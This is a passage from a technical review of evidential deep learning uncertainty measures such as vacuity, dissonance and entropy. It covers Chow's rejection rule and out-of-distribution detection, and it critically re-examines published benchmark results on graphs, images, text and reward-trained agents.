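As $x$ increases from 1, $h$ rises only from 0.423 toward 0.5, more and more slowly. An evidential network with $W = K$ and equal base rates never produces a parameter below 1, so the bracket stays within a narrow range and almost all the variation comes from $1/S$. Vacuity is $K/S$, so it is also proportional to $1/S$.

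Mutual information always lies between 0.265 and 0.333 times the vacuity with three classes, and between 0.374 and 0.45 times the vacuity with ten. With three classes, a prediction whose vacuity is at least 26% higher than another's must therefore also have higher mutual information. The two measures can rank predictions differently only when their vacuities are nearly equal, so a large gap between the measures' detection scores cannot come from the same Dirichlet outputs.

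In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), a reviewer of a paper on vacuity and dissonance called the split between them essentially the same as the one between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The reviewer suspected that mutual information and average entropy would allow many of the same behaviours. The bounds above support this for vacuity and mutual information.

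### A theorem about the five measures

*Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* also contains a theorem that relates these quantities, and Zhao gives the full proof. It assumes $W = K$ and equal base rates, and it measures entropy with logarithms to base $K$, so that the maximum is 1. It has three parts:

- For any opinion, vacuity plus dissonance is at most 1, and vacuity is greater than mutual information.
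- With no evidence, vacuity and predictive entropy are both 1, followed in descending order by average entropy, mutual information and dissonance, which is 0.
- With equal evidence for every class, predictive entropy is 1. As the evidence grows without limit, average entropy and dissonance approach 1, while vacuity and mutual information approach 0.

The proof that vacuity exceeds mutual information uses a third quantity, the expected KL divergence between two probability vectors drawn independently from the same Dirichlet distribution. This quantity equals $(K-1)/S$. Mutual information can't exceed it, and vacuity is slightly larger, at $K/S$.

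In the third part, Zhao ranks the measures from largest to smallest: predictive entropy, average entropy, dissonance, vacuity, mutual information. Most of this ranking follows from the first part. When the evidence is equal, average entropy is 1 minus mutual information and dissonance is 1 minus vacuity. Since vacuity is larger than mutual information, average entropy must be larger than dissonance. Dissonance exceeds vacuity only when each class has more than one unit of evidence, and the two are equal at (2, 2, 2), where each class has exactly one.

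The second and third parts describe only perfectly even splits. Zhao's commentary makes the stronger claim that entropy is 1 when either vacuity or dissonance is 0. The parameters (50, 1, 1) are a counterexample because they give a dissonance of 0 but an entropy of 0.17 on the same scale.

Zhao also uses the theorem to explain why vacuity detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic uncertainty did in an experiment. Zhao suggests that epistemic uncertainty may capture less information because it is always smaller. This does not follow, because detection depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. The experiment also measured a different quantity from the one in the theorem, which is the mutual information of a single Dirichlet distribution. It estimated epistemic uncertainty by dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and checks how much the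 outputs vary.

The thesis's second explanation is more convincing. In semi-supervised training, the network also sees unlabeled inputs, and if some of these are unfamiliar, it may learn to give stable outputs for them too. Zhao tested this with 50 labeled images of handwritten digits. After ordinary training on these, the average epistemic uncertainty was lower for digits (0.140) than for pictures of clothing (0.249), as expected. Zhao then added 49,950 unlabeled images, half of them clothing, and tried three semi-supervised methods. With all three, uncertainty was higher for digits than for clothing, for example 0.116 compared with 0.049. So the weakness came from how dropout behaved under this kind of training, and we can conclude little from it about entropy in general.

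### Is entropy the sum of vacuity and dissonance?

*Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes vacuity and dissonance as a decomposition of entropy, but it proves only that entropy reaches its maximum in two separate situations. One is when there is no evidence, where vacuity is also at its maximum. The other is when evidence is unlimited and evenly divided, where dissonance is at its maximum. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper warned that readers could take "decomposition of entropy" to mean that entropy equals the sum of the two.

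High entropy can come from a lack of evidence and strong conflict together. For example, the Dirichlet parameters (2, 2, 2) give maximum entropy, with vacuity and dissonance both at 0.5. Shi and colleagues write that high entropy comes from one or the other, but not both. However, the theorem covers only the two extremes, and this case lies between them.

With two classes and equal base rates, there is a real decomposition. Vacuity plus dissonance is then 1 minus the difference between the two belief masses, which is the same as the difference between the two probabilities. This gives

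$$\frac{u + \mathrm{Diss}}{2} = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the more probable class is wrong. For belief masses of 0.7 and 0.1 and a vacuity of 0.2, the dissonance and the chance of error are both 0.2. Entropy increases with the chance of error, so for two classes, ranking predictions by the sum of vacuity and dissonance gives the same order as ranking them by entropy.

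Entropy and dissonance stop matching at three classes, because dissonance doesn't depend on how many classes are tied. With no vacuity, dissonance is 1 whether two or three classes are tied. Entropy is 0.69 for two tied classes and 1.10 for three, and exponentiating it gives the number of tied classes ($e^{0.69} \approx 2$ and $e^{1.10} \approx 3$).

That difference affects how often the system will be wrong. A guess between two equally likely classes is wrong half the time, and a guess among three is wrong two thirds of the time. Dissonance can also rank predictions in the wrong order of error risk. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and no vacuity, the dissonance is 0.89, lower than for the two-way tie, although the chance of error is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Entropy ranks the two correctly, at 1.09 for the three-way split and 0.69 for the two-way tie.

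Entropy can also be misleading about the chance of error. Probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 have an entropy of 1.03, and probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have an entropy of only 0.74, yet the first prediction is slightly less likely to be wrong. The choice between the measures depends on the decision they are for.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining to answer costs a fixed amount $c$. If the system answers with class $i$, its expected cost is $1 - p_i$, so the best answer is the most probable class. It should decline when even that answer costs more than declining:

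$$1 - \max_i p_i > c$$

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. It only compares the largest probability with the threshold $1 - c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-class problem with $c = 0.2$. Once the probability of a class is known to be above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

The table applies the rule to two predictions with the same largest probability. The last column uses the opinion with the most vacuity that the probabilities allow.

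| Class probabilities | Chance of error | Entropy | Dissonance if vacuity is 0 | Vacuity and dissonance after maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.03 and 0.96 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.75 and 0 |

If the probabilities are correct, the system should decline both of these predictions when $c$ is below 0.5 and answer both when $c$ is above 0.5. A threshold on entropy, vacuity or dissonance could accept one and reject the other, but treating them differently would have no benefit.

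Chow's rule is the better guide when only the correctness of the top answer matters, but entropy is the right quantity when the system reports all its probabilities and is scored by the logarithmic loss, $-\ln p_y$ for the correct class $y$. If the reported probabilities are correct, the expected loss equals their entropy. If they are wrong, the expected loss is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the KL divergence between the true and the reported probabilities. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives the optimal rejection rule for this loss in terms of that divergence.

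Decisions with more complicated utilities depend on more of the probabilities, but still on nothing else about the prediction. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) treats abstaining as one action among several, each with a utility in every possible state of the world. An agent that maximises its average utility needs only the probability of each state, given what it has observed. An agent that wants the highest utility it can count on with, say, 90% probability can use a set of likely states, which the same probabilities determine.

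Those results assume that the agent knows the right probabilities. Simeone describes two approaches for an agent that has to learn them from limited data. A Bayesian agent averages over the probability vectors it considers possible and acts on the result. For a subjective opinion, this average gives the projected probabilities, so vacuity has no further role in a single, final decision. A more cautious agent keeps a set of plausible probability vectors and prepares for the worst of them. The width of that set affects its choice, so a measure of missing evidence is useful even for one decision.

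(For a policy network, Chow's rule needs the chance that an action is the right choice, which can differ from the probability of taking it.)

### When the probabilities are wrong

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that these probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep networks. An engineer can check the estimates against labeled test data for familiar inputs, but may have no such data for unfamiliar ones.

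Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show that the largest probability can fail as a guide to when to answer if some inputs belong to no known class. Suppose a parcel scanner has learned three kinds of parcel but also receives a fourth. For some image, the three known kinds are equally likely. The scanner gives each a probability of 1/3 whether the chance of the fourth kind is 1% or 99%, because its probabilities cover only the three known kinds. No threshold on the largest probability can separate these two cases, although the scanner should answer in the first and decline in the second if the penalty for declining is high enough.

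They derive the best rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach the same form with a slightly different definition of the costs. The system should decline when

$$r(x) + \kappa\, g(x) > \lambda$$

Here $r(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i$ is the chance of error if the input is familiar. The density ratio $g(x)$ is the density of unfamiliar inputs at $x$ divided by the density of familiar ones. The penalties determine the weight $\kappa$ and the threshold $\lambda$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, an input with $r = 0.4$ and $g = 0.1$ scores 0.41, so the system answers. An input with $r = 0.05$ and $g = 10$ scores 1.05, so the system declines, even though its top class has probability 0.95. If accepting an unfamiliar input carries no penalty, $\kappa$ is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's. If that is the only penalty, the rule depends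 only on $g$.

So the theory does call for two numbers, but they are not quite vacuity and dissonance. The number for familiar inputs is the chance of error, for which dissonance is a poor stand-in when there are three or more classes. Vacuity is a plausible stand-in for the density ratio if it really falls as the density of the training data rises. In the density-informed formula of Carlotti and colleagues, $u = K/(K + n\hat{d}(x))$, so

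$$\frac{u}{1-u} = \frac{K}{n\,\hat{d}(x)}$$

If $\hat{d}$ is the true density and unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere, $g$ is proportional to $u/(1-u)$. Vacuities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 then correspond to ratios of 1, 9 and 99, so adding vacuity to the chance of error would greatly underrate a vacuity of 0.99.

An evidential network's projected probabilities already partly reflect vacuity. In the earlier example with $W = 10$ and all ten units of evidence on one of ten classes, the largest projected probability is only 0.55, so Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$ would decline to classify the input without a separate vacuity check. But projection divides the uncommitted mass among the listed classes, leaving no probability for an answer outside the list. For the parcel scanner with no evidence, it still implies a 1/3 chance of being right.

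Franc and colleagues prove that no method trained only on familiar inputs can guarantee nearly optimal decisions for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. The training data are the same whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later, so they cannot determine $g$. This limit applies to both vacuity and mutual information. Franc and colleagues avoid it by also using unlabeled inputs recorded after deployment, which include both familiar and unfamiliar ones.

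### When the remedies differ

Chow's rule allows only two options, answering or declining. Other options are often available, and which one helps depends on why the system is uncertain. If it lacks evidence, someone can collect more data or take over the decision. If its evidence conflicts, the useful step may be one further observation that decides between the competing answers.

Shi and colleagues tested this idea in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. Labels near a boundary between classes sharpen it, but this is wasted effort if the boundary is in the wrong place because whole regions have no labels. Their system therefore picks the example with the highest value of

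$$\mathrm{Diss} + \beta u$$

where $\beta$ shrinks as labeling proceeds. Vacuity dominates the early choices, and dissonance the later ones.

They illustrate the problem with artificial data in three classes, each with a large cluster of 750 points and a small, distant one of 50. A softmax network trained on nine labeled points misclassified all the small clusters with high confidence, so selecting points by entropy would have missed them. Their network gave these clusters high vacuity and the borders between the large clusters high dissonance. Its predictive entropy was high in both places, so it gave no basis for choosing which to label first.

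Another experiment used handwritten digits, with five of the ten digits missing from the initial training set. Choosing examples to label by vacuity alone raised accuracy quickly at first, but it soon levelled off. Dissonance alone started slowly but finished higher, and entropy was roughly in between. The combined rule did best. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty require different labels at different times. *Evidential Deep Active Learning for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2025) also replaces entropy with a combination of ignorance and conflict when choosing examples.

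The result depends on how Shi and colleagues trained the network. They added a penalty that pushed evidence toward zero for groups of unlabeled examples far from the labeled ones, so training gave the network information about where it lacked data. An ordinary evidential network assigned low vacuity to the small clusters and high dissonance to places with no data nearby. The comparison with entropy was also uneven because, like others, it left out the mutual information of the same Dirichlet outputs. Mutual information follows vacuity closely, so using it would probably have selected similar examples in the early phase. Average entropy stays high where there is no evidence, so it might have done worse than dissonance in the later phase.

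More labels help lower dissonance when the network's decision boundary is in the wrong place. If identical inputs have different correct answers, more labels will not lower it, and only a new kind of observation can.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues make this kind of split with variance instead of entropy. They compute it separately for each class, which helps when mistakes about some classes are more serious than mistakes about others. For a Dirichlet distribution, the variance of a yes-or-no label for class $i$ is $p_i(1 - p_i)$, and the share of it that comes from not knowing the true probabilities is $1/(S+1)$. This share is 1/4 for (1, 1, 1) and 1/151 for (50, 50, 50), so variance also separates the two cases.

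### A worked decision

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a junction where exactly one of its three actions is safe, and its network gives each a probability of 1/3. A wrong action carries a penalty of 100. Calling the operator always produces the right action but carries a penalty of 30. The robot can also take another reading with a side camera, for a penalty of 5, and then act on what it sees.

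At a familiar junction with conflicting evidence, the network has learned to interpret the side camera, so the extra reading leads to the right action 90% of the time. The expected loss is 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. At an unfamiliar junction, the network cannot interpret the new image, so the robot incurs a loss of 5 for the reading and still has to guess.

| Junction | Act now | Take another reading | Call the operator |
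|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence, parameters (50, 50, 50) | 67 | **15** | 30 |
| Missing evidence, parameters (1, 1, 1) | 67 | 72 | **30** |

Without the side camera, vacuity would be useless here. Calling the operator incurs 0.3 times the loss of a mistake, so under Chow's rule the operator should be called whenever the largest probability is below 0.7, which is true of both rows. Vacuity becomes useful when the camera is available, because the camera's value depends on what information it would give the network, and this can't be determined from the current probabilities.

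If the two kinds of junction are equally common, always calling the operator costs 30 on average, and always taking another reading costs 43. Using vacuity to choose between these actions reduces the average cost to 22.5. Mutual information would work just as well, because any threshold between 0.007 and 0.265 gives the same choices. Predictive entropy is identical in both rows, so it cannot be used to make this choice.

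The saving is smaller if one kind of junction is rare. When 95% of these junctions are familiar, always taking another reading costs about 17.8, and a perfect vacuity score lowers this only to about 15.8. The saving is also smaller if vacuity is unreliable. When the two kinds are equally common, mistaking a familiar junction for an unfamiliar one adds 15 to the cost, and the opposite mistake adds 42. If vacuity misjudges both kinds at the same rate, the operator would do better to ignore it and answer every call once that rate exceeds about 26%.

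## Benchmarks on errors and unfamiliar inputs

Vacuity helped the robot's operator only as long as it usually distinguished the two kinds of junction. Benchmarks can measure how often such distinctions fail, because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong and which inputs come from outside the training data. From 2019 to 2021, researchers based mostly at the University of Texas at Dallas ran such tests on images, graphs and text. They reported that high vacuity indicates unfamiliar inputs and high dissonance indicates likely mistakes.

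A high AUROC in these tests doesn't confirm that a score measures what it is usually taken to measure. For example, if a network learns during training to assign high vacuity to unfamiliar images, vacuity will detect those images whether or not it measures missing evidence for other inputs.

### Teaching a network where evidence should be low

Labels alone say little about how much evidence a network should output far from its training data, so all of these studies added something to the training. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues did it with two extra terms in the loss:

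$$\text{classification loss} \;-\; \lambda_1 \,(\text{mean vacuity on outliers}) \;-\; \lambda_2 \,(\text{mean dissonance on boundary examples})$$

Minimizing the loss raises vacuity on the outliers and dissonance on the boundary examples. In the main test, a small image network learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer). Ships and trucks served as outliers during training, and dogs, frogs and horses were the unfamiliar images in the test. To find boundary examples, each image was matched with its ten most similar training images by raw pixels, and the labels of those ten were treated as observations. The 500 images with the highest dissonance among those labels formed the boundary set.

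This test scored every network by its entropy, so it compares training methods and does not show how well vacuity works as a score. The vacuity term raised entropy on the unfamiliar images, the dissonance term alone made little difference, and the two together raised it most. The published curves cover only the unfamiliar images, so a network that was uncertain about everything would have looked perfect.

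Zhao and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is more revealing. Three classes formed clouds of 1,000 points each near the middle of a square, and the training outliers sat in the two bottom corners. The trained network gave high vacuity along the whole bottom of the square but not at the top or the sides, which were just as empty of training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that vacuity should have been high there too. The network had learned to assign high vacuity to the area around its training outliers, rather than to every area without data.

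Hu and colleagues tried to use generated images to cover more of the space that the training images leave empty. They trained an image generator alongside the evidential network, teaching the network to give generated images high vacuity and rewarding the generator for images that received it. Early generated images look like noise and later ones resemble the training images, so the network trains on outliers at many distances from them. Before this training, the network gave almost any input a vacuity of about 0.2.

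*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. It also created artificial outliers by shifting the numerical representation of a training sentence slightly in the direction that most increased the classification loss.

Zhao's graph study needed no outliers. A graph here is a set of linked items, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and the network classifies each item (node) from its own features and those of its neighbours. The study computes a target amount of evidence for every node by counting the labeled nodes around it, with less weight for distant ones:

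$$\hat{e}_{jk} = \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of links on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$, and Zhao sets $\sigma = 1$. A labeled node contributes 0.24 units of evidence for its class at a distance of one link, 0.05 at two links, and 0.004 at three. A penalty then pulls the network's Dirichlet distribution toward this target.

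These amounts are small. With four classes, a paper with one labeled neighbour and three more labeled papers two links away gets 0.40 units of evidence, so its target vacuity is 0.91. That is high for a clearly familiar paper. The target can still rank nodes sensibly, because an isolated paper gets a vacuity even closer to 1.

### Dissonance and mistakes

The graph study has the most complete comparison, with vacuity, dissonance and entropy computed from the same network. It covers three citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed), two graphs of Amazon products that customers often buy together, and a graph of physicists linked by joint papers. Each network learned from only 20 labeled nodes per class. The table gives each measure's AUROC for ranking wrong classifications above correct ones. The last column uses the entropy of an ordinary softmax network.

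| Graph | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy | Entropy, softmax network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.706 | **0.824** | 0.777 | 0.796 |
| Citeseer | 0.654 | **0.740** | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| Pubmed | 0.641 | **0.733** | 0.707 | 0.685 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.660 | **0.893** | 0.832 | 0.868 |
| Amazon Computer | 0.650 | **0.878** | 0.836 | 0.817 |
| Coauthor Physics | 0.802 | **0.914** | 0.876 | 0.887 |

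Dissonance outperforms the same network's entropy on all six graphs, by 0.026 to 0.061. (Another table in the thesis lists the Pubmed results for this network as 0.699 for dissonance and 0.681 for entropy, which reduces that lead to 0.018.) Zhao also tested a plain evidential network without the distance penalty, and dissonance outperformed entropy there by 0.018 to 0.063, so the advantage comes from the dissonance measure rather than the penalty.

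A likely reason is that an evidential network's entropy mixes conflict with vacuity, and vacuity ranks mistakes poorly on these graphs. The softmax network has no vacuity, and its entropy is a stronger baseline. The plain network's dissonance scores only 0.02 higher than softmax entropy on average, and 0.005 higher on Pubmed. That comparison is also less exact because the two networks make different mistakes.

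The comparison omits the largest class probability, which Chow's rule uses for this task. This matters because entropy is a fairly weak baseline. *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked 14 methods by how well they found mistakes on several graphs. Ordinary softmax networks had an average rank (1 is best) of 5.4 when scored by the largest probability and 9.9 when scored by entropy. The paper adds that all the methods performed similarly, so the ranks may exaggerate the difference. Still, dissonance could beat entropy on every graph and be no better than the largest probability.

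The evidence is thinner for images and text. Hu and colleagues use box plots to show that misclassified images tend to have higher dissonance than correctly classified ones, while both have very low vacuity. The plots support this pattern but don't give an AUROC to compare with entropy. The text study also uses box plots, but of the square root of dissonance, which keeps the order of the cases but makes small values look larger. For example, 0.04 becomes 0.2.

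### Vacuity and unfamiliar inputs

To create unfamiliar nodes, Zhao left out one to four classes from each graph's labels and trained on the rest. A node from a left-out class belongs to none of the classes the network can predict, so this is a fair version of the parcel scanner problem. The table compares the plain evidential network with the full one, which has the distance penalty.

| Graph | Plain: vacuity | Plain: dissonance | Plain: entropy | Full: vacuity | Full: dissonance | Full: entropy |
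|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | **0.845** | 0.810 | 0.833 | **0.876** | 0.755 | 0.848 |
| Citeseer | **0.784** | 0.594 | 0.691 | **0.848** | 0.552 | 0.740 |
| Pubmed | **0.715** | 0.682 | 0.705 | **0.746** | 0.679 | 0.722 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.634 | 0.781 | **0.792** | **0.934** | 0.764 | 0.914 |
| Amazon Computer | 0.532 | **0.701** | 0.700 | **0.823** | 0.766 | 0.809 |
| Coauthor Physics | **0.882** | 0.858 | 0.876 | **0.913** | 0.876 | 0.898 |

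In the full network, vacuity is the best detector of unfamiliar inputs on all six graphs. In the plain network, it is far behind entropy on both Amazon graphs and close to guessing on Amazon Computer. Even dissonance detects unfamiliar products better on that graph, which reverses the claimed pattern. The thesis includes another network without the distance penalty, apparently of nearly the same design, whose vacuity beats its entropy on only two of the six graphs. On Cora, its vacuity scores 0.750 instead of 0.845. Vacuity is therefore an unreliable detector without help in training, and small differences in setup can change the result.

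Unlike the plain network, the full one also imitates the class probabilities of an ordinary network and averages over runs with dropout, but the distance penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Removing only that penalty lowers the AUROC on Amazon Photo from 0.934 to 0.640 for vacuity and from 0.914 to 0.798 for entropy. Much of the benefit therefore appears with either score.

The penalty also benefits from Zhao computing the target for every node in the graph, including the unlabeled, unfamiliar test nodes. Training can therefore lower the evidence for the same nodes used in the test. Most applications would lack this advantage. A robot, for example, can't do this for junctions it hasn't encountered yet. Zhao's tables also leave out a useful control, ranking the nodes by the target evidence itself, without a network. If that worked equally well, the subjective-logic formulas would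 only be rescaling a distance.

Zhao gave the distance penalty a weight of 0.001 in the tests on mistakes and 0.1 in the tests on unfamiliar nodes, so the two sets of results come from differently trained networks. An operator who wanted both measures from one network would have to choose a single weight.

### How much comes from the score

In their image experiments, Hu and colleagues report entropy for a plain evidential network, and both entropy and vacuity for the network trained with generated outliers, so readers can separate the effect of training from the effect of the score. Each row gives the AUROC for telling a familiar dataset from an unfamiliar one.

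| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Plain network, entropy | With generated outliers, entropy | With generated outliers, vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) and letters (notMNIST) | 0.878 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.750 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN) | 0.786 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 | 0.529 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Average of all 11 pairs tested | 0.715 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

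For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the new outlier training raises the AUROC of entropy by 0.236, and switching from entropy to vacuity adds 0.009. The averages also show a much larger gain from the training than from the switch. The switch still removes almost two thirds of the remaining wrongly ordered pairs, since it raises AUROC from 0.986 to 0.995, but entropy scores nearly as well as vacuity after the outlier training.

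Hu and colleagues got a surprisingly high 0.995 on CIFAR-100 from a 20-layer network without any real outliers. On the same pair of datasets, the five-network ensemble in the 2026 tests by Carlotti and colleagues reached 0.907. The setups differ, but with a gap this large, the 0.995 result should be independently reproduced before anyone relies on it.

The text study's comparison methods include a different control, an ordinary softmax classifier trained to give equal probabilities to every class on the same Wikipedia sentences. The classifiers sorted news articles into 20 topics (20 Newsgroups), questions into 50 types (TREC) or film reviews by sentiment (SST). All of them used BERT, a 2018 language network pretrained on a large body of text. Each figure is an average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets, including image captions, restaurant reviews and sentences from a translation test.

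| Training | Score | News topics | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | Largest probability | 0.918 | 0.635 | 0.756 |
| Softmax with Wikipedia | Largest probability | 0.986 | 0.953 | 0.867 |
| Evidential, no outliers | Entropy | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.690 |
| Evidential with Wikipedia | Vacuity | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.878 |
| Evidential with Wikipedia and shifted sentences | Vacuity | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.919 |

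With the same outliers, the evidential network leads the softmax network by 0.005 on news topics, 0.042 on questions and 0.011 on film reviews. About two thirds of the lead on questions comes from one unfamiliar dataset, the image captions. The two networks have different loss functions, so these small leads can't be credited to vacuity alone. Without outliers, the evidential network is worse than the softmax network on two of the three tasks, by a wide margin on news topics.

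### What counts as unfamiliar

One of the five unfamiliar datasets for the film-review classifier was IMDB, which also consists of film reviews. The full method separated the two sets of reviews with an AUROC of 0.977, which is a success on this benchmark. Yet a classifier that has learned sentiment from one collection of film reviews may well label another correctly. High vacuity on IMDB could therefore lead an operator to check many reviews that the system would have labelled correctly. Classes left out of training avoid this problem, since the network can't label their examples correctly.

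Even when average scores are good, the method can also flag many ordinary texts. For film reviews, the full method flags 23% of the ordinary texts when it catches 90% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over the five datasets. For the translation sentences, it flags 70%. An operator who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar text to expect has to plan for something closer to the worst case.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

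*EVINET* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the claimed pattern directly, using dissonance to find mistakes and vacuity to find unfamiliar nodes on five graphs. Its network learns the prior weight $W$ separately for each node instead of fixing it at the number of classes. The network builds a representation of "none of the known classes" and computes $W$ from it, so a node that fits this description gets a larger $W$ and a higher vacuity. This changes the meaning of vacuity, which can now be high because of positive signs that the node is new, as if the network had an extra class for novelty, as well as because of a shortage of evidence for the known classes.

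For unfamiliar nodes, vacuity had a higher AUROC than all nine competing methods on every graph. Dissonance was best at detecting mistakes, measured by the average error rate as the system answers more and more of the cases, starting with the least uncertain. On Amazon Photo, this average was 0.70% for dissonance and 1.08% for the next best method. At this network's accuracy, a random order would give about 5.2% and a perfect one about 0.14%.

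Most of this again comes from the network. Guan and colleagues also tested a plain evidential graph network on Amazon Photo. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar nodes was 0.911, compared with 0.985 for the full system. An ordinary network scored by its largest output before softmax reached 0.980. This baseline score takes one line of code and uses the overall level of the outputs, which softmax discards. On the other four graphs, the full system's AUROC was 0.018 to 0.040 higher than this baseline's. The comparison leaves out the full system's entropy, so the results don't show whether its vacuity and dissonance are better than its entropy.

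Yu and colleagues compare plain vacuity with the entropy of an ordinary softmax network, over eight graphs and five choices of left-out classes. Among the 14 methods, vacuity had an average rank of 9.5 for detecting unfamiliar nodes, slightly worse than entropy's 8.4. Averaging vacuity over neighbouring nodes improved its rank to 4.9. However, a similar use of neighbours improved the rank of a score based on an ordinary network's raw outputs from 9.1 to 6.0, so the benefit isn't specific to vacuity. Zhao's distance-based network had an average rank of 5.8. It did well on citation graphs, with a rank of 1.4 on Citeseer, but came last on a graph of computer scientists.

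The best average rank, 3.8, went to their own method, which attaches a small network to a finished classifier and trains it to output the total evidence. They prove, in a simplified two-class case, that the usual loss can approach its minimum while this small network gives every input the same evidence. That is the problem of constant vacuity again, and they add two penalties to prevent it. For a node whose largest softmax probability is $r$, one of the penalties on total evidence $e$ between 0 and 100 is

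$$(100 - e)^2 + \frac{1 - r}{r}\, e^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e = 100r$. On its own, this penalty would make the evidence 90 units at a largest probability of 0.9 and 50 units at 0.5, so vacuity would rank nodes exactly as the ordinary classifier's confidence does. The top-ranked vacuity in this benchmark is therefore partly learned from softmax outputs, but the other penalty and the network's learned features must supply the rest, since the largest probability alone ranked only 9.7.

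A scoring error may also explain some published results in which vacuity outperforms other measures. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that counting one class too many for the unfamiliar inputs raised vacuity's AUROC in one test from 0.58 to 0.85 without changing any prediction. When the class counts were equal, both vacuity and the largest probability detected the unfamiliar inputs only weakly in the main tests.

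Each of these newer benchmarks omits at least one of vacuity, dissonance and entropy, so Zhao's 2022 tables still seem to be the fullest comparison of the three from the same network. On the current evidence, vacuity does not reliably outperform entropy unless training or the graph provides information about which inputs are unfamiliar. Dissonance outperforms entropy more consistently at finding mistakes, but mainly on graphs. If such a table also included the largest projected probability, which the network already computes, it would show whether dissonance improves on the simplest rule for when to decline to predict.

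## Experiments with agents that choose actions

The most useful experiment for the robot's operator would compute vacuity, dissonance and entropy from the same action probabilities and compare how well each works as a warning, but nobody appears to have published one. Several studies combine subjective logic with agents that learn from rewards, but most of them don't measure the agent's opinion about its own actions. In some, the opinion comes from a classifier that the agent works with, and in others it is part of the environment.

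### Rewarding an agent for certainty

In the 2019 path-finding study by Zhao and colleagues, each link in a network of users holds one user's opinion about whether to trust another. If A trusts B and B trusts C, A can form an opinion of C without knowing C directly. The agent starts at A and moves from user to user until it reaches C. Its policy network gives every user a probability of being the next stop. The study measures the opinion that the path has built up so far, not the vacuity of those probabilities.

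A discounting rule builds this opinion. If A's opinion of B has belief $b_1$, and B's opinion of C has belief $b_2$ and disbelief $d_2$, then A's derived opinion of C is

$$b = b_1 b_2, \qquad d = b_1 d_2, \qquad u = 1 - b_1(b_2 + d_2)$$

The agent earns a reward of 1 if its path reaches the target. At each step it also earns ten times a certainty score, which is monosonance, 1 minus vacuity, or 1 minus dissonance, depending on the version of the agent.

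Zhao and colleagues used two datasets. The first was the trust network of the website Epinions, with 47,676 users. It contains no repeated observations of trust, so they simulated up to 38 per link, and they ran the agents on samples of 500 to 10,000 users. The second was a Philadelphia road network with 603 junctions and 708 roads. Each opinion in this dataset is about whether a road is congested at a given hour, and is based on real traffic speeds at the same hour in earlier weeks. In both datasets, the agents had to infer the opinions on a held-out 20% of links.

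On Epinions, the vacuity and monosonance rewards did about equally well and gave the most accurate predictions. The dissonance reward did worst, behind a baseline that chose paths at random. On the road network, vacuity came first when the agents varied in how many paths they could use. (The study shows these results as curves, without a table of values.)

The discounting rule explains why rewarding low dissonance failed. With two outcomes, dissonance is twice the smaller belief mass, so the derived opinion's dissonance is $b_1$ times that of B's opinion of C. If A knows nothing about B, $b_1$ is 0, and the opinion derived through B has a vacuity of 1 and a dissonance of 0. The path through B then receives the full reward for low dissonance, even though it provides no information about C. Zhao and colleagues also note that low dissonance can accompany high vacuity.

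If the code had used the misprinted balance formula discussed earlier, the dissonance for two outcomes would have been $1 - |b - d|$. Rewarding 1 minus this dissonance would have been the same as rewarding the true monosonance, $|b - d|$, so the dissonance agent should have done as well as the monosonance agent. It did worse, so the code probably used the correct formula.

The study did not test an entropy reward, but monosonance is a close substitute. With two outcomes and a base rate of 1/2, as in the road experiment, it ranks opinions exactly as low entropy would. Vacuity matched this entropy-like reward on Epinions and beat it in one comparison on the road network. This is some evidence in favour of vacuity, but only for opinions calculated from counted observations, and a policy's action probabilities are not calculated that way.

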